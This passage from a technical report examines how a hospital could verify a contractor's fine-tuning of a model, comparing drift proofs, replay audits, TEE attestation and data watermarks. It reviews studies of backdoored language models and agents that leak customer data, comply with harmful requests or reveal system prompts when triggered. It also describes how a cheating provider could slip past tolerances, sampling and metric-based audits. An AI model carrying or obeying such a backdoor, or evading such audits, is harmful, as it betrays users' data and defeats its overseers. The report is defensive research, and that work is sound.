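The proof sketch for the theorem mistakenly uses the same bound for two different claims. The bound shows that a small drift rarely produces a large projection, and the designers use this to set τ. To catch cheaters, they also need to show that a large drift often produces a large projection, which the bound doesn't establish. The generous values they suggest for ε make the problem worse. If ε is two to three times the norm of a legitimate update, a single weight could move by 9 to 13 times the norm of that entire update.

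The test looks repairable if the contractor proves a limit on the sum of the squared projections instead of on each projection separately. The average of the squared projections estimates ‖Δ‖² directly, and with 100 patterns the standard error on the norm would be about 7%. If only one weight has changed, the estimate is exact.

### Costs

The designers ran their prototype on a server with one A100 GPU and report these figures:

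| | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Norm test, one block | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
| Rank test (r = 8), one block | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| Sparsity test (k = 100), one block | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |
| Whole transformer, 7 billion weights | 3.8 MB | 310 ms |

The proof for the whole transformer took 8.2 minutes to generate, about as long as Liao and colleagues needed to prove four training steps on a model with 3 billion weights. FTI needs only one proof, however many steps the contractor ran.

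These figures come from a prototype, and the largest ones need independent confirmation. The paper's abstract describes tests on synthetic benchmarks and on GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019. The total of 310 milliseconds also depends heavily on batching. A Llama-style transformer of this size has 224 large matrices in its layers, so without batching, even the quickest of the three tests, at 5 milliseconds per matrix, would take 1.1 seconds. The designers do batch the checks, and they say their optimisations make verification 7.8 times faster than a naive version.

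### Merged adapters fail the exact rank test

A merged adapter reaches the hospital as W₀ + BA, rounded to the model's number format. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that should move by 0.0001 will move by 0.00012 or not at all.

The drift in the file is BA + E, where E contains the rounding errors. Each error depends on the exact value of one base weight, so E has no low-rank structure. In the small example above, changing one entry from 10 to 11 raised the rank from 1 to 2. With millions of unrelated errors, a 4096 by 4096 drift will almost certainly have the full rank of 4096. An honest contractor then fails the rank-8 test, and would still fail if the policy allowed rank 16 or rank 1,000.

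Someone who holds both files can still recognise the adapter. For example, a rank-8 update might move weights by about 0.0001 in a matrix whose weights are all near 0.02. If the update's strength is spread evenly over its eight directions, each has a singular value (a measure of its strength) of about 0.14, while the strongest direction in the rounding noise has a singular value of about 0.005. The exact test can't use that difference because it counts a tiny singular value the same as a large one.

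A proof for merged models would have to show that the drift is a low-rank matrix plus a small remainder. FTI policies can require the drift to have both low rank and a small norm, but that is a different condition, and the merged model still fails it. Allowing a remainder would also let a dishonest contractor make some changes beyond the low-rank update. In the same example, changes of up to half a BF16 step per weight could have a combined norm of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for the adapter.

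The exact rank claim therefore suits adapters that the host keeps separate from the frozen base when it runs the model. If the contractor discloses such an adapter, the hospital can read its maximum rank from the shapes of B and A, so a proof is useful only when the adapter stays secret.

### A small drift can carry a backdoor

Even a sound limit on drift tells a verifier little about behaviour, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August 2026. The model uses short sequences of input tokens to look up learned values in a large memory table, and a gate controls how strongly those values affect the rest of the computation.

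Fogel and colleagues left the table and the main network untouched. They retrained only the six tensors (arrays of weights) that connect the two, which contain 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. The aim was a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained a separate copy for each of two public sets of harmful requests, and tested it on requests it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how often each model gave a genuinely harmful answer:

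| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model scored 84% and the original 87%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

Whether FTI would catch this attack depends on the policy. FTI's detection tests used synthetic poisoning that changed 1% of the weights, about 50 times the share that BadEngram changed. A sparsity limit of 0.1% for the whole model would let BadEngram through, while a policy that froze those six tensors would stop it. A rank limit of 8 on the two large matrices among them might also stop it, since Fogel and colleagues did not limit rank during training. Their experiment doesn't show whether a low-rank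 version would work as well.

FTI's designers expect backdoors to stand out because inserting one typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular weights. But all six tensors in BadEngram belong to one layer out of 48. A second experiment, on a model with 14.2 million weights, suggests that attackers also benefit from keeping the drift small. When Fogel and colleagues let the attack alter about 39,000 rows of the memory tables instead of 72, its success rate stayed about the same (95.9% against 96.6%), but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99.6% to 89.3%, which would have made the larger edit easier to notice.

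Fine-tuning can also do unintended damage. Help Net Security reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. The FTI paper acknowledges that its proofs limit only how the weights change, so an adversary who stays within the permitted drift may still cause harmful behaviour.

The hospital can require that weights the contractor has no reason to touch stay unchanged, and it can check this just by comparing digests. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's files with a list of digests signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen checkpoint, rejected the altered one and identified exactly the six changed tensors. As they point out, it would also accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

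## Can fine-tuning be checked by re-running it or by trusted hardware?

A hospital that has the base model, the records and the settings can check the contractor's training by repeating it and comparing the weights, without a cryptographic proof of each step. Repeating all of the training takes about as much computation as the original, so most schemes repeat only a random part. If the contractor won't show its weights, trusted hardware can repeat the training.

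### Proof-of-learning

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an early scheme for checking training by re-running parts of it. As *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the trainer keeps a log and at intervals saves the current weights, the exact examples used, signatures of those examples, and the settings. The verifier picks an entry, loads the weights saved before it, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the log.

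Because of rounding, even an honest re-run rarely gives identical weights, so the verifier has to accept any result within some distance δ. This tolerance must be large enough to cover ordinary differences between machines, and a cheater can exploit all of it. One group published practical attacks on the tolerance in 2022. In 2023 the group that proposed the check published more attacks and conceded that nobody can yet formally prove this kind of check is robust.

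Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *REPLAYAUDIT* that proof-of-learning also prioritizes the largest updates when choosing what to repeat. A cheat who knows this can keep the forged updates small.

### Making two runs agree exactly

Two honest runs can differ because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, just above 256, the 16-bit format BF16 can hold only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because each addition rounds back down, but adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a finer format, where the discrepancies are much smaller, but they can grow during training because each step uses the result of the previous one.

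A verifier must therefore either tolerate small differences or get both sides to round the same way. Optimistic Verifiable Training (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does the second. The trainer computes at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different GPU can then copy those decisions. "Optimistic" means everyone accepts the result unless an auditor disputes it.

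Verde (Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order, so different GPUs give identical results. Several providers run the same job. If their answers differ, a referee traces the disagreement to a single operation and recomputes only that. This works as long as at least one provider is honest. Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues, 2026), a component for such systems, reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, so the auditor could avoid buying the same GPU.

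### How often a random check misses

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals, the contractor tampers with one of them, and the hospital replays 100 chosen at random. The hospital will miss the tampering 90% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, it would have to replay 950.

In general, if k of N intervals are bad and the hospital replays s of them, the chance of missing all the bad ones is

C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

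where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 100 replays out of 1,000, this is close to 0.9ᵏ. It falls to about 35% for ten bad intervals and 1% for 44. Random checks are therefore good at catching a contractor who skips half the training to save money, since that affects hundreds of intervals. They are much worse at catching sabotage, which may need very few.

In a 2026 test reported by Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used only ten poisoned training examples to plant a flaw in an open-weight model. The model then reliably wrote code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The test took about an hour and cost less than $100.

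If the contractor put all ten examples in a single batch of 16, the hospital's 100 replays would miss them 90% of the time, although one update might not be enough to plant the flaw. If each example fell in a different interval, the hospital would miss them all 35% of the time. If the run went over the data three times and the examples landed in 30 different intervals, it would miss them all about 4% of the time.

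A bigger dataset makes poisoning harder for the hospital to catch. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor a language model, whatever the model's size. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. Adding clean data therefore does little to weaken the poison, but it makes a fixed number of spot checks less likely to find it. If ten intervals are bad, one hundred replays have a 65% chance of catching at least one in a run of 1,000 intervals, and about a 10% chance in a run of 10,000.

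All of this assumes that the contractor departs from the declared data during training. If the contractor slips the ten examples into the dataset before committing to it, all 1,000 intervals will replay perfectly.

### AFTUNE: replaying blocks inside a TEE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for clients who never see the model's weights. The client supplies the data and settings, and the provider trains on ordinary GPUs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side then re-runs selected pieces of the training and reports to the client only whether the results matched.

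Training entirely inside the TEE would be simpler but isn't practical on such hardware. The test machine gave its TEE at most 16 GB of memory, too little for a large language model with its gradients and optimiser state. Even a small image model took about 31 times as long to train there as on a GPU. AFTUNE therefore works in pieces:

1. Before agreeing any contract, the provider publishes a digest of its base. The client hashes its own training inputs and labels.
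2. The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps, for example four layers over eight steps.
3. During training it saves and hashes what crosses the edges of each block. This means the activations going in and out, the gradients coming back, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of the eight steps. It sends the hashes to the client.
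4. When training is over, the client chooses blocks. The TEE loads each one, compares the saved data with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks that the results agree within a tolerance.

The provider computes nearly all the hashes, so it could hash false values. But each block's output is the next block's input, and the same hash is used for both. A provider who falsifies one value must either falsify the neighbouring blocks too or leave a block whose output doesn't follow from its input. The chain ends at the published digest of the base and the client's own inputs and labels, none of which the provider can alter.

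Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 examples. Training took 76.1 seconds instead of 62.8, an increase of 21%, which rose to 33% with the AdamW optimiser. By comparison, the zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step by Liao and colleagues multiplied the time by more than 100. AFTUNE's saved data took up 146 GB. If the 117,247 children's hospital records in the triage study by Aljohani and colleagues were about as long as these examples, the saved data for a single pass over them would take up around 8 TB.

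Checking takes much longer than recording. The TEE needs 48 seconds for one block, and this run had roughly 130 of them. A single TEE would take nearly two hours to check everything, for a run that lasted just over a minute. Several TEEs can share the work, but most clients would check only a sample. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances of detection for blocks of four layers by eight steps:

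| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |

Poisoned examples enter through the first layers, so the paper suggests that a client worried about poisoning should check only the blocks there. It reports a 97.8% detection rate for this strategy when the client checks 10%. But the run has only 16 such blocks, and the poisoned examples can fit in two of them. Checking 10% of the 16 would mean one or two checks, which would find the poison at most 24% of the time. The reported rate makes sense if the 10% refers to all the blocks in the run, because that many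 checks would cover nearly all of these 16.

They also apply the same strategy to a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. These would occupy at least 22 input blocks, so checking a tenth of input blocks would catch the attack 90% of the time. Paxton-Fear needed ten examples, which fit in one block, so the same check would catch them about 10% of the time.

AFTUNE accepts small differences, as proof-of-learning does, so Jin and colleagues measured how much an attacker could do within the tolerance. The smallest weight change that planted a backdoor, even for a single example, was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But they tested only an attacker who changes the weights all at once. Tiny changes could also add up over several hundred blocks, because the TEE starts each block from the recorded weights. The same could happen under the tolerance that Akgül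 and colleagues allow.

The same system can check individual answers from the finished model, which would help the hospital if it suspected the hosting firm of running a cheaper model. On the two language models tested, recording the evidence made answers 4% to 15% slower. For these checks, the tolerance is a problem at ordinary precision because the changes an attacker needs to make in the activations can be as small as BF16 rounding errors. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers.

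### ReplayAudit: sealed records and exact replay

ReplayAudit, which Xia, Xu and Wang built for LoRA, needs neither the TEE nor the tolerance, but an auditor has to see the model, the checkpoints and the training batches.

The client and provider first sign a specification that includes commitments to the base and the dataset. At each training step, the provider adds a record to a hash chain. The record contains digests of the batch and of the training state before and after the step, plus the reported loss and update size. Every few steps, the provider also saves the complete state: the adapter, the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generator and the position in the data. If any of these were missing, an honest replay could diverge from the original run.

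The provider then seals the whole record before a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will check. For each of these steps, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the steps up to it and requires every bit to match. The simpler working prototype draws the random numbers locally and checks digests of the batches without proving that the batches belong to the client's dataset.

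Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights and got identical results every time, provided the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software. The method slows training because the provider can't use the fastest GPU routines. On a 7-billion-weight model, total training time rose by 13% for short examples and 50% for long ones. The records accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase.

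In one trial, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps and planted three deviations: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Of ten randomly chosen steps, the first seven checked passed. The auditor then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 rejected both.

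Xia and colleagues also tried ranking the steps by how unusual the reported losses and update sizes were, and directing most of the checks to the top 15%. In three 200-step runs where they raised the learning rate fourfold at five steps in each, the top 15% contained 9 of the 15 altered steps. When they skipped updates instead, it contained 1 of 15, fewer than expected from a random choice.

The savings vary accordingly. On a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-weight model, they asked how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of five bad steps:

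| | Random checks | Ranked checks |
|---|---|---|
| Raised learning rate | 37 (265 s) | 12 (135 s) |
| Skipped updates | 37 (265 s) | 46 (365 s) |

They could calculate these numbers only because they knew which steps were bad, and a hospital wouldn't know that. The provider also writes the reports used for the ranking. In a 200-step run, Xia and colleagues replaced the reports for the skipped updates with smoother values. The ranking then caught none of the skipped updates, and the ranked method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random choice. Ranking may help to find mistakes, but the hospital would do better to choose steps at random if the provider is cheating deliberately.

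For a run this short, sampling may not save time. Checking all 100 steps took 766 seconds, because the auditor checked each step separately and replayed 395 steps in total. At that pace, a single re-run from start to finish would take about 200 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 random checks. Sampling saves time only when the run is long compared with the number of steps the auditor has to replay.

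### What a hardware attestation contains

AFTUNE uses the TEE to check parts of a run, so its attestation covers the checking program and not the training. A provider with protected GPUs could run the whole training inside protected hardware and have that attested. Such GPUs are now appearing, though Jin and colleagues note that support is inconsistent across the accelerators used for training. An attestation of this kind of run would contain:

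- the measurement of the training code;
- the version of the processor's security firmware, and whether anyone had switched on debugging, which would let outsiders look inside;
- a short field that the training code fills in itself;
- a signature, with certificates that lead back to the chip maker.

On Intel's processors, the third item can hold 64 bytes, which is enough for a digest of a longer list naming the base, the dataset, the settings and the finished weights. The list should also include a random number from the hospital, or the contractor could reuse an old attestation.

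The hospital can use the measurement to identify which code ran, but not to judge whether the code is any good. Someone has to publish the source, and the hospital or its auditor has to rebuild it and confirm that it gives the same digest. The attestation also doesn't show that the data is sound, since the processor will sign a correct run on poisoned records too.

The hospital must also trust that the processor's signing keys are still secret. Anyone who extracts a key from one processor can sign a statement about a training run that never took place. This risk is serious because the party with physical access to the machine is often the one the hospital is trying to check. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a probe costing less than $1,000 on a server's memory bus to recover keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE from the scope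 of their design. A hospital can lower the risk by asking the contractor to train on a cloud run by somebody else, because the contractor would then need help from the cloud's staff to fake the attestation.

### vTune: test examples hidden in the data

A customer who can't see the weights, the logs or the hardware can still put something recognisable into its own data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues call their version of this vTune. Suppose the hospital supplies the training records:

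1. It picks a phrase to serve as a trigger and another to serve as a signature. In vTune, a language model writes both to suit the subject of the dataset, and makes the signature long and unpredictable enough that no model would produce it by accident.
2. It copies a few records, adds the trigger to the end of each prompt and puts the signature at the start of each answer.
3. It shuffles these copies into the dataset, where they make up less than 1% of the examples, and hands everything to the contractor.
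4. When the model comes back, the hospital sends it prompts with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears.

The count gives a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had never been trained on the planted examples. Suppose an untrained model would produce the signature at most once in 100 million attempts. If the signature appears five times out of five, the p-value is at most (10⁻⁸)⁵ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Zhang, Pal and colleagues report p-values of about this size on models that include Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4, with no loss of quality on the models' actual tasks. The provider does about 1% more work, and the customer needs only a few queries. The signature never appeared in 100 prompts without the trigger.

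A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰ is overwhelming evidence that the model learned from the planted examples, but it doesn't show how many steps the contractor ran or whether it kept to the settings. A contractor who trained on a random half of the data would still have used about half of the planted examples, and might well pass. So the hospital can't tell from the test how much of the dataset the contractor used. Jin and colleagues say that vTune catches only a provider who skips fine-tuning altogether. That seems too harsh, since a provider who used a small enough part of the data would miss most of the planted examples.

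vTune also can't show that the contractor used only the hospital's data. The contractor could train on everything the hospital sent, add ten poisoned examples of its own, and pass with the same p-value. vTune is itself a harmless backdoor, and like Paxton-Fear's attack, it works because a model can learn a hidden response from very few examples.

### What each method assumes about the base

| Method | What it takes as given | If the provider keeps the base secret |
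|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The log starts from the agreed base | The verifier can't repeat the steps |
| Optimistic Verifiable Training, Verde | Everyone starts from the same weights | Whoever repeats the training must be given the weights |
| AFTUNE | The base matches a digest published before the contract | It works, but the client sees only the digest |
| ReplayAudit | The base matches the commitment in the specification | The auditor must be allowed to see the weights |
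| Training inside a TEE | The base matches the digest in the attestation | It works, but the client sees only the digest |
| vTune | The base doesn't already produce the signature | It works, but doesn't identify the base |

Hawkeye only reproduces arithmetic, so it adds no assumptions. Repeating a run exactly doesn't help if the base model is flawed, because both runs start with the same flaw.

A digest of the base is still useful. In a small-scale test by Xia and colleagues, the provider could swap the base undetected when the step records omitted the digest of the specification. vTune doesn't protect against such a swap, so a contractor could fine-tune a cheaper model than the one it promised, and the signature would still appear.

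When the base is secret, the hospital can't check the digest against a copy it downloaded itself. Jin and colleagues argue that publishing the digest before any contract protects the client, because the provider can't yet tailor an attack to that client. This rules out a backdoor made for one hospital after it signs, but not one aimed at hospitals in general or one the provider unknowingly picked up from poisoned training data. The digest would also stop the provider from quietly replacing the file later, so if someone found a backdoor in it, the provider couldn't claim to have used a different base.

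## Does a backdoor planted before fine-tuning pass the proof and survive the training?

Suppose the contractor's base model already contains a backdoor, without the contractor's knowledge, when the contractor computes its digest. The contractor then trains on the right records, follows the declared settings and delivers the result. The model will pass verification whether the hospital checks a zero-knowledge proof, repeats the run or relies on trusted hardware. Whether the backdoor still works depends on how the training affected it, which has to be tested by experiment.

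### An honest run from a bad base

A proof of fine-tuning takes the weights behind h₀ as given. If one honest contractor downloads a clean base and another downloads a backdoored copy, the hospital will accept both proofs.

So the acceptance itself tells the hospital nothing about the base. Write B for "the base has a backdoor" and A for "the hospital accepts the proof". By Bayes' rule,

P(B | A) = P(A | B) P(B) / P(A)

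An honest contractor's proof always passes, so P(A | B) and P(A) both equal 1, and P(B | A) = P(B). If 10 of 1,000 honest contractors started from a backdoored base, the hospital would accept all 1,000 proofs, and 1% of the accepted models would have a backdoored base, the same share as before the proofs were checked.

If contractors who use bad bases also cheat more often during training, rejecting those who cheat removes some of the bad bases too. But a contractor who wants a backdoor in the product doesn't need to cheat during training. It can pick a base that already has one and follow the declared procedure exactly. The better the hospital's checks on training, the more attractive this strategy is to a saboteur.

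The proof lowers the hospital's risk because it rules out backdoors that a contractor adds by departing from the declared run. The digest also identifies the base model file, so anything the hospital learns about that file from other sources applies to its own model.

A limit on drift can work against the hospital here, because a tighter limit lets the contractor's training remove less of an inherited backdoor.

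### A weight that training never touches

A small example shows why training can leave a backdoor intact. A layer with two weights, W₀ = [1, 5], computes 1 × x₁ + 5 × x₂. Here x₁ represents the clinical content of a nurse's note, and x₂ is 1 if the note contains the trigger phrase and 0 otherwise. A higher output means a less urgent patient. The layer outputs 1 for an ordinary note, (1, 0), and 6 for the same note with the trigger added, (1, 1).

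The contractor now fine-tunes the layer to output 2 for the note (1, 0). None of its records contains the trigger, so x₂ is always 0. With the loss ½(Wx − y)², where y is the correct answer, the gradient is (Wx − y) times the input. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 proceeds as follows:

1. The layer outputs 1, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). The weights become [1.5, 5].
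2. The error is now −0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). The weights become [1.75, 5].
3. Further steps bring the weights as close to [2, 5] as the contractor likes.

The second entry of the gradient is the error times x₂, which is zero at every step, so the weight of 5 never changes. After training, the layer gives the correct 2 for an ordinary note and 7 for a note with the trigger. A clean base with weights [1, 0] would have the same error and loss at every step and end at [2, 0]. The two finished layers agree on every note without the trigger.

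Real training differs from this example in several ways, though none of them reliably removes the 5.

AdamW's **weight decay** shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million. After 3,125 steps, a weight of 5 would be 4.98, and halving it would take almost 700,000 steps.

LoRA freezes the 5 and adds an adapter BA. B starts at zero, but A starts with random numbers, say [0.5, −0.3]. The gradient never changes the −0.3, because x₂ is always 0. But as B grows to fit the task, it multiplies the −0.3 too. With small steps, B ends near 0.94, so the layer's second weight becomes 5 + 0.94 × (−0.3), or about 4.72. If the random number had been +0.3, the weight would have risen to about 5.28. Whether the backdoor weakens or strengthens depends on the random start, because the gradient doesn't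 act to remove it. Weight decay doesn't help either, because it shrinks only the adapter, not the frozen 5.

In a deep network, a trigger phrase and ordinary text activate many of the same features, so x₂ is rarely exactly zero. If the training note reached this layer as (1, 0.1), the gradient would change both weights, in a direction that depends on the task. Training towards an output of 2 would raise the second weight from 5 to about 5.05, while training towards 1 would lower it to about 4.95. Changes in earlier layers also alter this layer's inputs, which can weaken the backdoor by accident. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

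Adding the note (1, 1) with the correct answer 2 to the training data would fix the toy layer, because the only weights that fit both notes would be [2, 0]. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't write that example on purpose, though its records might contain a similar one by chance.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors planted in language models could persist through safety training, and it drew wide attention to the problem. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) examined the question in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or browsing the web.

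Researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models on customer-service conversations from an online shop, with a large share of poisoned examples. When a certain innocuous-looking privacy notice appeared in the data an agent was reading, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server and then finished the job as usual. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean data for another business, airline bookings. The clean sets had 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, 70 of them about airlines and the rest general examples of tool use.

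Before this clean training, the backdoor already worked on 98.1% of airline tasks in the model with 7 billion weights, although the attackers had planted it using only shop conversations. Its success rate on those tasks stayed above 90% after full fine-tuning on the clean data, and was 100% after LoRA training at rank 8 on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. The agents also got better at their legitimate work at first, so a developer watching the task scores would have seen only improvement.

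The fine-tuning in these airline tests was fairly light. For full fine-tuning, Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate they had used to plant the backdoor. Even the largest clean set gave only about 310 steps. Their LoRA learning rate, 0.00001, was also well below the values people often use with adapters. A contractor who used a higher learning rate or trained for more steps might have weakened the backdoor more.

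A second experiment, on web browsing, answers part of this objection. Its clean data came from the collection the attackers had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed, and its learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than in the airline test. The attack's success rate was still 100%. But as in the toy layer, the clean data had no examples that paired the trigger with the right behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy, didn't remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a backdoored shop agent for completing 200 clean tasks. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during training, so the agent was never penalised for leaking data. Even if the trigger had appeared, the reward wouldn't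 have discouraged the leak, because the agent could leak the customer's details and still complete the task.

A hospital has a further reason to worry about a base model from an unknown publisher. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets whoever planted it extract the data that someone else later uses for fine-tuning. The extracted text matched the training data more closely as the number of passes over the data rose from one to ten, probably more because repetition helps the model memorise records than because the backdoor grows stronger. Either way, although a zero-knowledge proof hides the patient records from the auditor, the finished model could still reveal them to anyone who knows the trigger.

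### A trigger that ordinary text contains

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model backdoor that fine-tuning did weaken. Its trigger is the length of the input rather than a phrase. Once the input reaches about 64 tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives it and usually wants to keep private. Before further training, the backdoor worked on every test input of 67 or 68 tokens.

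Wen and colleagues planted the backdoor using a set of programming exercises, then fine-tuned the model on AG News, a collection of news articles labeled by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

The type of trigger may explain part of the fall. Many AG News articles are above the length threshold, and each one trained the model on a triggered input with a correct answer, like the extra example that repairs the toy layer. This wouldn't happen with a poisoned phrase, which won't turn up in a news article. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but another of their experiments fits it. They planted length triggers while mixing in clean examples that met the trigger condition and had correct answers. Raising the number of these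 examples from 20 to 100 cut the success rate from 96.9% to 78.1% for a trigger at one exact length, but only from 98.0% to 94.9% for a trigger covering everything above a threshold. So contradictory examples weaken a backdoor, but it may take many of them when the trigger covers many different inputs.

A rate of 40% is still a serious failure. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. A length trigger can also go off without an attacker, for example when a triage model receives an unusually thorough note.

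### What image models show about removal

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor comes from image models, in a 2024 paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues that appeared at the WWW conference in 2025. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* mainly presents a lasting attack, TransTroj, and compares it with two older attacks, BadEncoder and NeuBA. Wang, Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned backdoored versions of three models for 20 epochs (passes over the data) on each of six image collections.

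The BadEncoder backdoor often disappeared during fine-tuning. In a ResNet-18 model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 9.8%, about what an attacker would get by chance with ten classes. But in the same type of model fine-tuned on photographs of pets, it still worked 81.3% of the time. NeuBA's success rate also varied widely, from 2.9% to 82.0%. On one dataset, it was 97.3% after two epochs and 46.3% after twelve, so the length of training mattered.

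These comparisons need some care because Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that rival attacks fade. They also extended NeuBA from two-class tasks to tasks with many classes, which it was not designed for. BadEncoder's earlier successes came in a different setting, where the user freezes the pre-trained model and trains only a small classifier on top. Its poor results under full fine-tuning suggest that a backdoor can depend on the base weights remaining unchanged. This matters for LoRA, which also freezes the base weights, although an adapter can change the output of every layer it is attached to.

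TransTroj kept a success rate between 91.5% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model and image collection. A model represents each image internally as a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack gives a triggered picture nearly the same embedding as genuine pictures of a target class, such as dogs. Fine-tuning on a task that includes dogs then teaches the model to keep recognising that embedding as a dog. The overlap between the backdoor and the training data protects the backdoor here because pictures of real dogs support it, whereas the overlapping example in the toy layer contradicted the backdoor and removed it.

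Wang and colleagues also tried to remove their own backdoor. Before fine-tuning ResNet-18 on the pet photographs, they replaced some of its later layers with random numbers. The backdoor kept working until the replacement reached the last four of the 17 convolutional layers. Its success rate then fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, and the model's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.5%. When they instead switched off half of the network's channels (groups of related outputs), the backdoor still succeeded 89.6% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 76.7%.

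The results that come with a starting figure are easier to compare side by side:

| Backdoor | Clean training | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak, airline agent (7 billion weights) | Full, up to 5,000 examples | 98.1% | Above 90% |
| Same agent | LoRA, 500 or 1,000 examples | 98.1% | 100% |
| Data leak, web agent | Full, with the poisoned examples removed | 100% | 100% |
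| Data leak, shop agent | Reinforcement learning, 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Prompt leak triggered by length | News articles | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| TransTroj, Caltech 101 images | Full, 20 epochs | 99.7% (after epoch 1) | 98.7% |
| NeuBA, Caltech 256 images | Full, 12 epochs | 97.3% (after epoch 2) | 46.3% |

In the first two rows, full fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor than LoRA did, but the method may not explain the difference. The two runs also differed in learning rate and number of examples, and there were only 25 airline test tasks, each run three times. None of these studies varied the method while keeping everything else fixed.

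The tests also differ in whether the backdoor must survive a defender's fine-tuning or an ordinary user's. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests both in turn. It first fine-tunes each backdoored model on a clean version of the dataset that the attacker poisoned, as a defender might, and then trains the model on programming and mathematics, as an ordinary user might. The web-agent test uses the defender's kind of fine-tuning, and the airline and news tests are closer to ordinary use. A hospital's contractor is an ordinary user and won't have a clean copy of an unknown attacker's dataset.

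How strongly a backdoor is connected to the task probably affects its survival more than any single training setting. Triggers that never appear in the clean data tend to survive because nothing corrects them, while those that appear there with correct answers get weaker. A backdoor like TransTroj survives because the clean data keeps reinforcing the class it imitates. A hospital can't use these patterns to predict whether a trigger it doesn't know about will survive.

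*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a dummy backdoor to remove backdoors whose trigger is unknown, on the premise that different backdoors rely on shared mechanisms inside a language model. If a method like this turns out to be reliable, a contractor could include it in the declared training procedure. A proof could then show that the contractor carried out the method correctly, but not that it worked on that particular base model.

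### BadBone: a backdoor that needs the customer's help

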